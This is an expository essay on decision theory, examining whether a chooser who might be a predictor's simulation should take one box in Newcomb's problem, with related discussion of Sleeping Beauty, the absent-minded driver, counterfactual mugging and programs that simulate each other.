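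Neal suggested in 2006 that the simulated chooser might care about what the real one receives because she sympathises with her, or because she had meant to give the money to a good cause all along. The second reason needs no theory about how people relate to their copies, since someone who wants a charity to have the money wants that whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. Most people have some aims of this kind, such as plans for their children, and these aims would need to account for only a small part of the money's value to bring w above 0.001.

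### Whether self-interest extends to a copy

In his 2026 paper, Neal goes further and says that it would be bizarre for the simulated chooser to have no sympathy for the real one, because their thoughts are nearly identical and she is never sure that she isn't the real one. The second reason adds little, because the calculation already accounts for her uncertainty through s, while w measures what she wants assuming she is simulated.

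He also doubts that such selfishness is coherent. It would have to rest on a concern for "me" that is separate from any concern for people who resemble me. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so this attitude would leave me with no concern for my future self. Decisions have their effects in the future, so an egoist who thought this way would have no reason to do anything for herself.

That is a good argument against someone who cares only about her present, momentary self. But most egoists also care about their future selves, because those people will develop out of who they are now, remember today, and carry out plans they are making today. This concern doesn't depend on resemblance. You may have less in common with yourself in forty years than with a twin today, and still save for your own retirement rather than the twin's. The real chooser closely resembles the simulated one but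 doesn't develop out of her, since both developed out of the person in the examination room.

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is a relation other than identity, which Uzquiano, in *What Matters in Survival*, defines as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, this relation can branch, so one person can have it to two future people. Parfit reports that David Lewis described such a division as two persons who share their early stages. On that description, the simulated and real choosers overlap in the examination room, and an egoist there could care about both futures. Once they separate, the simulated chooser's thoughts don't cause the real one's, so an egoist could say that her concern for the other chooser ends there. That view is coherent, though it might be unattractive.

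Parfit's Branch-Line Case is the closest to the simulated chooser's situation. A scanner on Earth records a man's body and brain without destroying them, and a machine on Mars builds a replica. The man then learns that he will die of heart failure within days, while the replica will live another forty years. Parfit holds that they are two people, since the replica feels nothing when the man pinches himself, but he argues that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. In Parfit's later description (1987), the replica consoles the man by promising to look after his children and write the book he had planned.

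Like Parfit's man on Earth, the simulated chooser will soon stop existing while someone just like her lives on. She is the copy and the survivor is the original, whereas the man is the original and his replica survives, but it is hard to see why an egoist should care about that difference. The replica won't remember the man's last days, just as the real chooser won't remember what the simulated one thought. If Parfit is right about the man, then w should be close to 1 for the simulated chooser too.

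Many readers find Parfit's verdict hard to accept, and *Fission, sameness, and survival* offers one explanation. The paper argues that Parfit's relation also holds from one branch to another, which would make each branch survive in the other. This would help a defender of the simulation argument, but the paper presents it as a problem for Parfit, partly because the relation may then fail to capture what people ordinarily mean by survival. Someone who keeps to the ordinary meaning will say that the man on Earth dies and that his replica's good fortune belongs to someone else.

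Neal hasn't ruled that position out, but at even odds his argument doesn't require him to. Anyone who thinks the replica's forty years would be some real comfort to the dying man probably gives the real chooser's money more than a thousandth of its ordinary weight. This leaves only people who would feel nothing for their copies and who want money only for themselves.

But decision theorists usually stipulate a chooser much like that. Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem require participants to care only about the money they obtain, and not about what any other participant receives. If these conditions are read strictly, w is 0 for the simulated chooser. His reply is therefore more convincing about real people than about the chooser in the textbook problem, unless "the money you obtain" already means the money the real chooser obtains.

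This ambiguity disappears if the chooser's goal doesn't mention the chooser. If an agent wants a particular bank account to hold as much as possible, every copy of it has the same goal. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* suggests that anyone designing an agent to maximise utility would want it to care about its real counterpart. The designer could achieve this by giving the agent a goal that doesn't mention the agent itself. Before the examination, a selfish person would also want her simulation to care about her, but that gives a selfish simulation no reason to do so.

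### No real game

A simulated chooser, even a generous one, can help the real chooser only if a real chooser exists. If someone can simulate your thoughts this accurately, the whole scenario might be invented, with no real chooser and no money. Neal says this would be a major worry in reality, but he sets it aside.

Suppose that in such a case nothing you care about depends on which boxes you take. Let a be your probability of being the real chooser, and b your probability of being a simulation whose choice decides what goes into a real box. If you care fully about the real chooser, then:

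Gain from one-boxing = b × 1,000,000 − a × 1,000

The probability that there is no real game doesn't appear. If you put it at 90% and divide the rest equally between a and b, the gain from one-boxing falls from $499,500 to $49,950 but stays positive. Two-boxing is better only if b is less than a thousandth of a. That could happen even if you thought you were probably simulated, if you also thought almost no simulations had a real game behind them.

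The worry is a bigger problem for your reasons to believe the rules. Everything you know about the predictor, including her record and her promise to fill the box according to her forecast, comes from memories that a simulator could have made up. Someone simulating you for another purpose, such as making a threat, might also respond to your choice in ways the payoff table leaves out.

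## How probable it is that you are the simulation

If the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, there are two choosers, and nothing in your experience suggests which one you are. Neal therefore gives each possibility a probability of one half. The exact figure hardly matters with the traditional prizes, since CDT recommends one-boxing whenever the probability of being simulated is above 1/1001. But a less accurate predictor might simulate only some of the people she examines. You then don't know whether a simulated chooser exists, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate the probability that you are one. With some prizes, whether CDT recommends one box or two depends on which method you use.

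### A predictor who simulates only on tails

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she ignores you and puts the million in the opaque box with a 50% chance. If it lands tails, she simulates you and puts the million in only if the simulated chooser takes one box.

If your policy is to one-box, the million is there after half of the heads tosses and all of the tails tosses, or 75% of the time. If your policy is to two-box, it is there after only half of the heads tosses, or 25% of the time. One-boxing is the better plan to make in advance, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $251,000.

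When you stand in front of the boxes, you could be the real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails, or the simulated chooser after tails. Cooper and colleagues point out that this has the form of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday with a drug and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the rules but can't tell what day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

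### Halfing and thirding

Halfers give heads a probability of 1/2. Their rule keeps the prior odds of the possible worlds and divides each world's probability among the choosers in it. In the predictor's case, heads keeps its probability of 1/2 and the two tails situations get 1/4 each, so your probability of being the simulated chooser is 1/4.

Thirders say the probability that you are the simulated chooser is 1/3. They weight each situation by the expected number of choosers in it. Each of the three situations arises in half of all cases, so all three get equal weight.

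Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets out the intuitions behind both answers. Beauty already knew on Sunday that she would wake up during the experiment. She learns nothing new when she wakes, so a halfer thinks her confidence in heads should stay the same. A thirder starts from the awakenings, which Beauty can't tell apart. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. But these frequencies don't settle the argument, because the coin would still land heads in half of the experiments, and the two sides disagree about whether to count experiments or awakenings.

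The rules also give different probabilities for heads if you find out that you are the real chooser. Under thirding, the probability rises to one half, because two equally likely situations remain. Under halfing, it rises to two thirds, because the discovery rules out half of the tails cases and none of the heads cases. Two thirds is an odd result for a fair coin, since you knew all along that there would be a real chooser. Halfers who follow David Lewis accept it. Others, known as double halfers, keep the probability at one half before and after the discovery, and have to give up the standard rule for updating beliefs.

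The debate has continued for more than twenty-five years. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues against Lewis's followers by supposing that Beauty dreams. While she is dreaming, her probability for heads is one half. The researchers wake her on more days after tails, so being woken that day is evidence for tails and should lower her probability for heads below one half. Ackermans claims the argument uses only principles these halfers already accept.

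### When the rules give different advice

The gain from one-boxing under CDT is still the probability that you are simulated times the prize in the opaque box, minus the probability that you are real times the visible $1,000. If the prize is $1,000,000, the gain is $249,250 under halfing and about $332,667 under thirding, so CDT recommends one-boxing under both rules.

Suppose instead that the opaque box holds at most $2,500:

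| | Probability that you are simulated | Gain from one-boxing under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | 1/4 × 2,500 − 3/4 × 1,000 = −$125 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 × 2,500 − 2/3 × 1,000 = +$167 |

A halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes, and a thirder who follows CDT takes only one. The best plan to make in advance is to take one box, which has an expected payoff of $1,875, compared with $1,625 for taking both. The thirder therefore acts as she would have planned to, while the halfer gives up $250 on average.

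The halfer's choice also depends on how the predictor makes mistakes. A second predictor might always run one simulation but have an assistant who fills the box wrongly one time in four. She too is right 75% of the time, and every policy has the same expected payoff as before. There are now always two choosers, so halfers and thirders agree that you are simulated with probability one half. If you are simulated, taking one box raises the probability of the $2,500 from 25% to 75%, which is worth $1,250. Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing is 1/2 × 1,250 − 1/2 × 1,000, or $125, so the halfer takes one box. The halfer therefore chooses differently with two predictors who offer the same expected payoff for every policy, which is hard to defend if money is all she cares about.

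With the traditional prizes, the dispute matters only when the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. Suppose a predictor simulates people with probability 2R − 1 and guesses the rest of the time, so that it is right with probability R. CDT with thirding then recommends one-boxing for any R above 50.05%, the same threshold above which one-boxing is the best plan to make in advance. CDT with halfing recommends it only above about 50.10%.

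### The absent-minded driver

Thirding matches the best plan here because of a general result that economists proved while studying forgetfulness. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

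He can't plan to leave only at the second exit, because he won't be able to tell which exit it is. If he has to choose the same act for every exit, his best plan is to keep driving and sleep at the motel. But when he reaches an exit, having expected to drive past them all, he thinks there is an even chance that it is the second. Leaving now would be worth 2 on average, which is better than the motel. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing unexpected.

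He can do better by randomising. If he continues at each exit with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is therefore 4p(1 − p) + p². The best advance plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

Suppose he has adopted this plan and arrives at an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so under thirding he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. To apply CDT, he also has to hold fixed what he does at the other exit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that choosing differently here does not cause him to choose differently there. If he continues at the first exit, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from the rest of the trip. So:

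Value of leaving now = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Value of continuing now = 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable, meaning it is still permissible under CDT once you expect to follow it.

Halfing would lead the driver to abandon the plan. He sees only the first exit on a third of trips and both exits on the rest, so a halfer's probability of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. He would then rather continue, because continuing is worth 5/3 and leaving is worth 4/3.

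He would also abandon the plan if he kept the thirder's belief but assumed that he would do the same thing at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that he could then stick only to a policy of leaving with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver faces no paradox, because he has different things to consider when he plans and when he acts, and that careful analysis finds no inconsistency between the two. Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about which beliefs the driver should have, and they thought it was an extra assumption that he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. They also worried that whether he reaches the second exit depends on what he does at the first, whereas decision theory normally requires states of the world to be independent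 of one's acts. This last worry doesn't apply to the predictor who tosses a coin, because the number of choosers there depends only on the coin.

### Why thirding fits causal decision theory

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the result for the driver holds in general. If you or exact copies of you make every choice that depends on your policy, the best advance plan is always ratifiable for someone who combines CDT with thirding.

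Slightly raising a policy's probability of one-boxing makes everyone who follows it a little more likely to one-box. The resulting change in expected payoff is a sum over the situations they could be in. Each situation contributes the effect of one-boxing there alone, multiplied by the expected number of choosers in it. (When the change is small enough, you can ignore the chance that it alters two choices at once.) CDT with thirding adds up the same effects with the same weights, then divides by the total expected number of choosers so that the weights become probabilities. No small change can improve a policy that is already the best, so under CDT with thirding no act has a higher expected payoff than following that policy.

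The relation holds exactly in the $2,500 example, where the coin-tossing predictor creates one or two choosers, 1.5 on average. Multiplying the thirder's gain of $166.67 by 1.5 gives $250, the amount by which the one-boxing plan beats the two-boxing plan.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer turned this into a complete test in 2022, which Cooper and colleagues restate. A policy is ratifiable for CDT with thirding if and only if the expected payoff initially changes at a zero or negative rate as you shift from the policy towards any particular act. The best policy always passes, but so can a much worse one, and even the worst of all if that rate is zero for every act. Jessica Taylor had proved a related result in a 2016 post about agents without memory, and Cooper and colleagues list her among those who have argued that followers of CDT should suspect they are simulations.

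In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Conitzer shows that a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest expected payoff in games where the total payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each awakening. A predictor who runs at most one simulation creates such a game. The simulated choice determines whether the million is there, the real choice determines whether you get the thousand, and neither choice affects how much the other adds to the payoff. CDT with thirding therefore requires one-boxing in the cases considered so far whenever it is the best plan.

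### Matching a belief rule to a decision theory

The philosopher Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that a rule for self-locating belief has to be judged together with a decision theory. Thirding suits CDT, and halfing suits EDT. The predictor who tosses a coin shows the difference. With $1,000 in the transparent box, each combination recommends one-boxing only if the opaque prize is large enough:

| | One-box if the opaque prize is above |
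|---|---|
| Best advance plan | $2,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $2,000 |
| EDT with halfing | $2,000 |
| CDT with halfing | $3,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $1,500 |

A thirder who follows EDT one-boxes too readily because she counts the second chooser twice. She gives tails extra weight because it produces two choosers, and she then treats her own choice as evidence about what both of them do. A halfer who follows CDT does neither, so she one-boxes too reluctantly. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT each count the second chooser once. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) defines two standards for a rational policy, one pairing CDT with thirding and the other pairing EDT with a form of double halving. It shows that the two standards agree whenever the player never faces two situations she can't tell apart in a single run.

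Much of the argument for these pairings uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that a halfer's beliefs can cost her money. In their problem, which was Sleeping Beauty under another name, she would accept a bet that paid $1.10 if the coin landed one way and cost her $1 at each of two awakenings if it landed the other way. That gives her an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock made the loss certain by adding a bet before the experiment. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfing, discusses Briggs's version.

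In a version of Hitchcock's bets with convenient sums, a bookmaker starts on Sunday by offering Beauty a bet that wins her $15 on tails and loses her $15 on heads. At each awakening, he offers her another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If she is a halfer who follows CDT, she thinks each bet is fair, and a few extra cents will persuade her to take it. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. Either way, she loses about $5 overall.

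A thirder who follows CDT refuses the second bet because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. A halfer who follows EDT also refuses it, because accepting would be evidence that she accepts at every awakening and so would lose $20 if the coin landed tails.

A similar set of bets guarantees a loss for a thirder who follows EDT. Suppose the Sunday bet wins her $25 on heads and loses her $25 on tails, and the bet at each awakening loses her $30 on heads and wins her $10 on tails. When she wakes, she expects to make 2/3 × $20 − 1/3 × $30, or $3.33, by accepting, since on tails she would accept at both awakenings and win $20 in total. But with the Sunday bet included, she loses $5 on heads ($25 − $30) and $5 on tails ($20 − $25).

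A halfer could reply that the bets show a fault in CDT, not in her beliefs. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* supports her with an example. Two people each have a box they can open. Each does better by opening their own box whatever the other does, but if both open, each can expect to lose $10. If the two are clones who are sure to act alike, EDT recommends leaving the box shut and CDT recommends opening it. Clones who follow CDT therefore end up worse off than if both had left their boxes shut, although neither has strange beliefs about probability. So the bets against Beauty give a follower of CDT a practical reason to be a thirder, but they can't show that halfing is a mistake about the evidence.

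EDT with halfing may not avoid guaranteed losses either. In a 2015 paper, Conitzer argued that in a variant of Sleeping Beauty, followers of EDT will accept bets that guarantee them a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument requires Beauty to treat her choice as evidence about what she does at awakenings where her information is different but symmetrical. If she treats it as evidence only about awakenings where she knows exactly the same things, she avoids the loss.

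Conitzer's 2017 paper gives conditions under which a thirder who follows CDT is safe from Dutch books. Beauty must know in advance which bets she will be offered and remember them when she wakes. Her bets must not affect when she wakes or what her other bets pay, and she must get the same offer at awakenings she can't tell apart.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

Predictions based on several simulations don't meet the second condition, because one chooser's vote can change what another's is worth. Neal's predictor who goes by the majority of three simulations is an example. There are always four choosers, so halfers and thirders agree that you are simulated with probability 3/4. If everyone takes one box with probability p, the majority does so with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the real chooser can expect:

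Payoff = 1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

The slope of this function is 6,000,000 × p(1 − p) − 1,000, which is zero at the best policy, where p is about 0.99983.

For one chooser who expects the others to follow the policy, CDT weighs the chance that she casts a deciding simulated vote against the chance that she is real and loses $1,000:

Gain from one-boxing = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000 = 1,500,000 × p(1 − p) − 250

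This is a quarter of the slope, as the theorem requires for four choosers. The gain is zero at the best policy, so the policy is acceptable under CDT. Neal adds that the policy is stable. If you considered a slightly higher p, the gain would become negative and you would want to lower p again, and if you considered a slightly lower p, you would want to raise it.

But the best policy isn't the only one that CDT approves. If p is 0, so that everyone always takes both boxes, the gain from one-boxing is −$250. A single simulated chooser who took one box would lose the vote by two to one, and a real chooser who did so would give up $1,000 for nothing. Someone who expects herself and all her copies to two-box therefore has no reason, according to CDT, to do anything else:

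| Probability of one-boxing | Expected payoff | Does CDT approve? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000.00 | Yes |
| About 0.00017 | $999.92 | Yes, but the policy is unstable |
| About 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | Yes |
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | No |

The policy in the second row is the worst, and it is ratifiable only because the gain from one-boxing is zero there too. In the last row, one-boxing with certainty earns a million dollars, but CDT rules it out because each chooser expects the others' votes to be enough without hers.

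So under the theorem, a follower of CDT can carry out the best plan but doesn't have to. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that problems of this kind always have at least one ratifiable policy, but someone who finds several needs a further reason to choose among them. She could adopt the one with the highest payoff, though CDT as stated doesn't require it. Someone who follows EDT and regards her own p as evidence of everyone's p needs no further reason, because she compares the payoffs directly and picks 0.99983.

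In practice, the two-boxing policy would be hard to maintain. One-boxing yields a gain once p, the probability that the other choosers take one box, exceeds about 1 in 6,000. Each further increase in p makes one-boxing look better, until the policy is close to the best one. Only a chooser who was extremely confident that her copies would two-box would keep two-boxing, although a lifelong defender of two-boxing might be that confident.

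### Whether the evidence requires any particular probability

These calculations assume that some probabilities of being simulated are more reasonable than others. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies this for what she calls pure self-locating uncertainty, where you know what the world is like but not which of several people with identical experiences you are. In her example, taken from Elga, Dr Evil receives a credible message that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him, so he no longer knows whether he is the original. If you wake without an alarm, you can estimate the time from how long people usually sleep. Dr Evil has no similar basis for an estimate, because no physical process placed him in one body instead of the other.

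Adlam concludes that probabilities in such cases only express how much you care about each of the people you might be. For example, physicists worry that the universe may contain huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, have experiences just like yours, and nearly all vanish within a moment. You might still bet as if you were certain not to be one, because a Boltzmann brain wouldn't last long enough to benefit from winning. Adlam thinks nobody is rationally required to care about such beings equally, or at all.

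If she is right, a two-boxer who sets her probability of being simulated below 1/1001 makes no mistake, even when she knows that the predictor always runs a simulation. On this view, there is also little difference between thinking that you are unlikely to be the simulated chooser and caring little about what the simulated chooser achieves. When the predictor tosses a coin, the facts about the coin still fix the probability of heads at one half, but you can divide the other half between the two tails choosers as you like. Your probability of being simulated can then be anything from 0 to 1/2. With a million dollars in the opaque box, nearly all of that range favours one-boxing. With $2,500, one-boxing is better only above 2/7, and CDT gives no definite advice. (Adlam sets mixed cases like Sleeping Beauty aside, but says in a note that her view seems to favour double halfing.)

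Her argument applies only if the choosers' experiences are exactly alike. In another of her examples, experimenters copy a person and dye one copy's hair blue and the other's green, and one of the dyes stings the eyes. The copy with sore eyes can ask whether the person with sore eyes has blue hair, which is an ordinary question about the world. Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being perfectly. If he is right, a real and a simulated chooser will usually differ in some memory or sensation, and you can ask whether the person with exactly your experiences is real or simulated. An outsider who knew what those experiences were, but not what kinds of errors simulations tend to contain, could reasonably consider the two equally likely.

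If the probability that you are simulated expresses what you care about, and you want the real chooser to have as much money as possible, then the probability must be above 1/1001, because one-boxing is the policy that best serves that goal. This reverses the original argument by Neal and Aaronson, who start from the probability that you are simulated and conclude that you should take one box. Here, you adopt the probability because taking one box is the better policy.

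### Deciding without the probability

Armstrong would avoid the question. He points out that a probability alone doesn't tell Beauty what to do, because she also has to know whether to take her decisions at other awakenings into account. A halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT generally act alike, so their choices don't reveal which probability they believe. His method, anthropic decision theory, relies only on what halfers and thirders agree about, such as the chances of the coin, what the copies want, and that the copies are identical. One of his principles is that you can commit yourself to a future decision, unless your later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences.

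Someone who wants only to maximise the real chooser's money could use this principle in the examination room. Both the simulated and the real chooser would remember her commitment and share her goal. With $2,500 in the opaque box, she compares $1,875 with $1,625 and commits to taking one box. With three simulations, she commits to one-boxing with probability 0.99983 rather than to any of the poor policies that CDT also approves.

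The method depends heavily on what the copies care about. Armstrong distinguishes between a Beauty devoted to an impersonal cause, one who wants everyone to do well, and a selfish one who cares about no other version of herself. A commitment made in the examination room would not bind a selfish simulated chooser, because she no longer wants what the person there wanted. Armstrong also thinks Hitchcock's and Briggs's betting arguments make an unstated assumption about how much the copies value one another, so he doesn't accept that these arguments establish thirding in general.

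Armstrong's method is simpler than combining CDT with thirding, but it makes no use of the chooser's uncertainty about whether she is simulated. She takes one box because that was the best plan, and it would also have been the best plan against an accurate predictor who had never simulated anyone. A follower of CDT can agree about the plan and still take both boxes when she comes to choose. If she wants a reason to one-box that comes from the effects of her choice, she still needs to give some probability to being the simulated chooser. Armstrong doesn't claim that his theory is ideal, only that those who follow it can secure certain gains.

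## The same argument in other prediction problems

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT takes one box whether or not the predictor simulates her, so only followers of CDT need the simulation argument to justify doing the same. In two related problems, both theories recommend departing from the plan that was best in advance, because the chooser learns something before she acts that removes EDT's reason to follow it. The possibility of being simulated then matters under both theories. It also matters when computer programs can simulate each other before deciding whether to cooperate.

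### Paying after the coin lands tails

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a predictor called Omega that tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. Omega is completely honest and can work out what you would do. You will never meet it again, and your decision will have no other effects.

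Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. If you had known about the game in advance, CDT would have recommended signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. But you hear about the game only after the coin has landed, when paying would cost you $100 and bring you nothing, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT does too, because you already know how the coin landed, and learning that you had paid would only tell you that you were $100 poorer.

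One of Nesov's readers suggested an everyday parallel. While you are out, a lottery company comes to your house with its last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Most people would feel that they owed Bob the money. Other readers pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you a winning ticket even if you wouldn't have repaid him for a losing one. Nesov's stipulations remove any benefit of paying, such as keeping a friendship.

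Suppose now that Omega predicts by simulating this very request. If the coin lands heads, it creates a simulated chooser, tells her that the coin landed tails, and asks her for $100. If she pays, Omega gives the real person $10,000. If the coin lands tails, it skips the simulation and asks the real person. Having just heard the request, you could be either of them. Each situation arises in half of all cases, so thirding gives each a probability of one half. If you want the real person to have as much money as possible, then under CDT:

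Gain from paying = 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950

Halfing gives the same answer, since exactly one person hears the request whichever way the coin lands. EDT also values paying at $4,950, because there is no second chooser. In Newcomb's problem, EDT's figure was almost double CDT's because your act was also evidence about a second chooser's choice. CDT recommends paying whenever your probability of being simulated is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

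If Omega predicts without a simulation, perhaps from a statistical profile, everyone who hears the request is real and the coin did land tails. Paying then loses $100 with no chance of a gain. So the predictor's method matters more here than in Newcomb's problem, where EDT had a reason to one-box that didn't depend on the method.

Thirding and halfing give different expected gains from paying if Omega makes its prediction before tossing the coin. Omega then always runs a simulation, but uses the result only if the coin lands heads. You could be the simulated chooser in a case where the coin lands heads, the simulated chooser in a case where it lands tails, or the real chooser after tails. Thirding assigns each case a probability of 1/3, so the expected gain from paying is 1/3 × $10,000 − 1/3 × $100 = $3,300. Halfing assigns 1/2 to the heads case and 1/4 to each of the others, so the expected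 gain is 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/4 × $100 = $4,975.

Both rules favour paying at those stakes. Now suppose Omega asks for $101 and offers only $100 after heads, so that a plan to pay loses 50 cents on average. Under CDT, a thirder refuses because she expects to lose 33 cents by paying, while a halfer pays because she expects to gain $24.75. Halfing made the halfer too reluctant to one-box in Newcomb's problem with the coin-tossing predictor, but here it makes her too willing to pay, because it underestimates the probability that she is the person who loses the money.

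A chooser who pays because she may be simulated doesn't have to care about events that never happened. If she is simulated, the coin did land heads, and a real person is about to receive $10,000 or nothing. But someone who is sure the coin landed tails, and who pays only because paying was the best plan, gives up $100 for $10,000 that nobody will receive.

But the simulation argument conflicts with two of Nesov's stipulations. Omega is supposed to be honest, yet it tells the simulated chooser that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. Nesov also says that paying changes nothing else in reality, which is false for her. If you are certain of either point, you know that you are real, and both theories tell you to refuse. (Nesov was careful to block another way for the payment to do some good. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the coin might land heads in another branch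 of the universe, so he asks us to assume that it lands the same way in nearly all of them.)

### When you can see into both boxes

Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the big box only if she predicts that you will leave the small box whether you see that the big one is full or empty.

Whether you see a full box or an empty one, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, and this time CDT and EDT both recommend it. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, while most people who take both get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed functional decision theory, count such results as evidence that one-boxing is rational. A follower of EDT would do better not to look inside the box, because she would then face the ordinary Newcomb problem and take one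 box.

A predictor who works by simulation has to find out what you would do if you saw a full big box and what you would do if you saw an empty one, so she can run a simulation of each case. Only one of the simulated choosers sees what the real chooser will see, because the real box can't be both full and empty. So the box in front of you may be simulated, and you can't be sure from looking at it whether the real one contains a million dollars or nothing.

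What you should infer also depends on what you expect yourself to do. Suppose the predictor is perfect, you know that she always runs both simulations, and you care about the real chooser's money. The table shows how much you gain under CDT by leaving the small box behind:

| | You expect always to leave the small box | You expect always to take it |
|---|---|---|
| You see a full box | You are equally likely to be real or simulated: +$499,500 | You must be simulated: $0 |
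| You see an empty box | You must be simulated: +$1,000,000 | You are equally likely to be real or simulated: −$500 |

If you always leave the small box, the large box will be full in reality, so only a simulated chooser can see it empty. If she took the $1,000, she would cost the real chooser a million dollars. CDT therefore recommends the best plan, which is to leave the small box even when the large one looks empty.

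It also approves of always taking both boxes, as it did when the predictor went by the majority of three simulations. One simulated chooser would achieve nothing by leaving the small box, since the other would still take it and the predictor would leave the real box empty. But a chooser who thought the other simulated chooser had more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the small box would do better to leave it too. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, also shows that CDT with thirding, which she calls SIA, can approve of plans that aren't the best. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is the view that you should follow the best plan whatever you have since learned.)

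The bad policy is possible only because of the predictor's rule. Suppose instead that she runs one simulation, with a full box, and fills the real box if and only if the simulated chooser leaves the small one. Anyone who sees a full box should then leave the small one, even if they had expected to take it. Anyone who sees an empty box knows they are real, because this predictor never shows a simulated chooser an empty box, and they should take the $1,000.

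So far we have assumed that any simulated chooser is there to help the predictor fill the boxes in the game described to her. But someone might simulate you in this game to decide how to fill the boxes in another, where the million is there only if you would take the small box. In that case, taking both boxes would help the real chooser. Let a be your probability of being real, b your probability of being simulated for the game you were told about, and c your probability of being simulated for the reversed game. With the one-simulation rule, if you see a full box:

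Gain from leaving the small box = (b − c) × 1,000,000 − a × 1,000

If a and b are each 40% and c is 20%, the gain is $199,600. If b and c are equal, the two kinds of simulation cancel out and you should take both boxes. So you need a reason to think that one choice is more likely than the other to help the real chooser, and knowing that you are probably simulated doesn't give you one by itself. You have such a reason if you have good evidence that this predictor uses simulations for this game, since the reversed game is only speculation, but not if you have merely concluded that any scene might be staged.

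Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* raised a similar problem with a predictor called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you were sure to meet one or the other, paying Omega would be the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega was below about 33%. Some readers answered that you should think about Omega because Omega is in front of you and No-mega isn't. That reply is good if you know you are real, but it is less convincing if you may be simulated, because No-mega would have to simulate a meeting with Omega to find out whether you would refuse.

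Transparent boxes create a further difficulty for selfish choosers. Before anyone looks, a person who wants the money for herself has reason to hope that all her copies will leave the small box. Once she sees that the large box is empty, if she cares only about her own future, she no longer gains from helping anyone who sees it full. If she thinks there is an even chance that she is real, she can expect to gain $500 on average by taking the small box. Someone who plans to give the money to charity doesn't face this conflict.

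### Programs that simulate each other

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no built-in predictor. Each player does better by defecting (betraying the other), whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Neal argues that CDT is right to advise against cooperating in the usual version, where the players care only about their own payoffs. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies what happens when the players are computer programs and a device can simulate their meeting before they act.

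A single simulation does not help the programs cooperate. The device runs copies of both programs and shows the real programs what the copies did. A program that has watched a simulation knows that it is real and that its opponent will act without seeing its choice, so it defects. Since the real programs will defect whatever the copies did, the copies have no reason to cooperate either.

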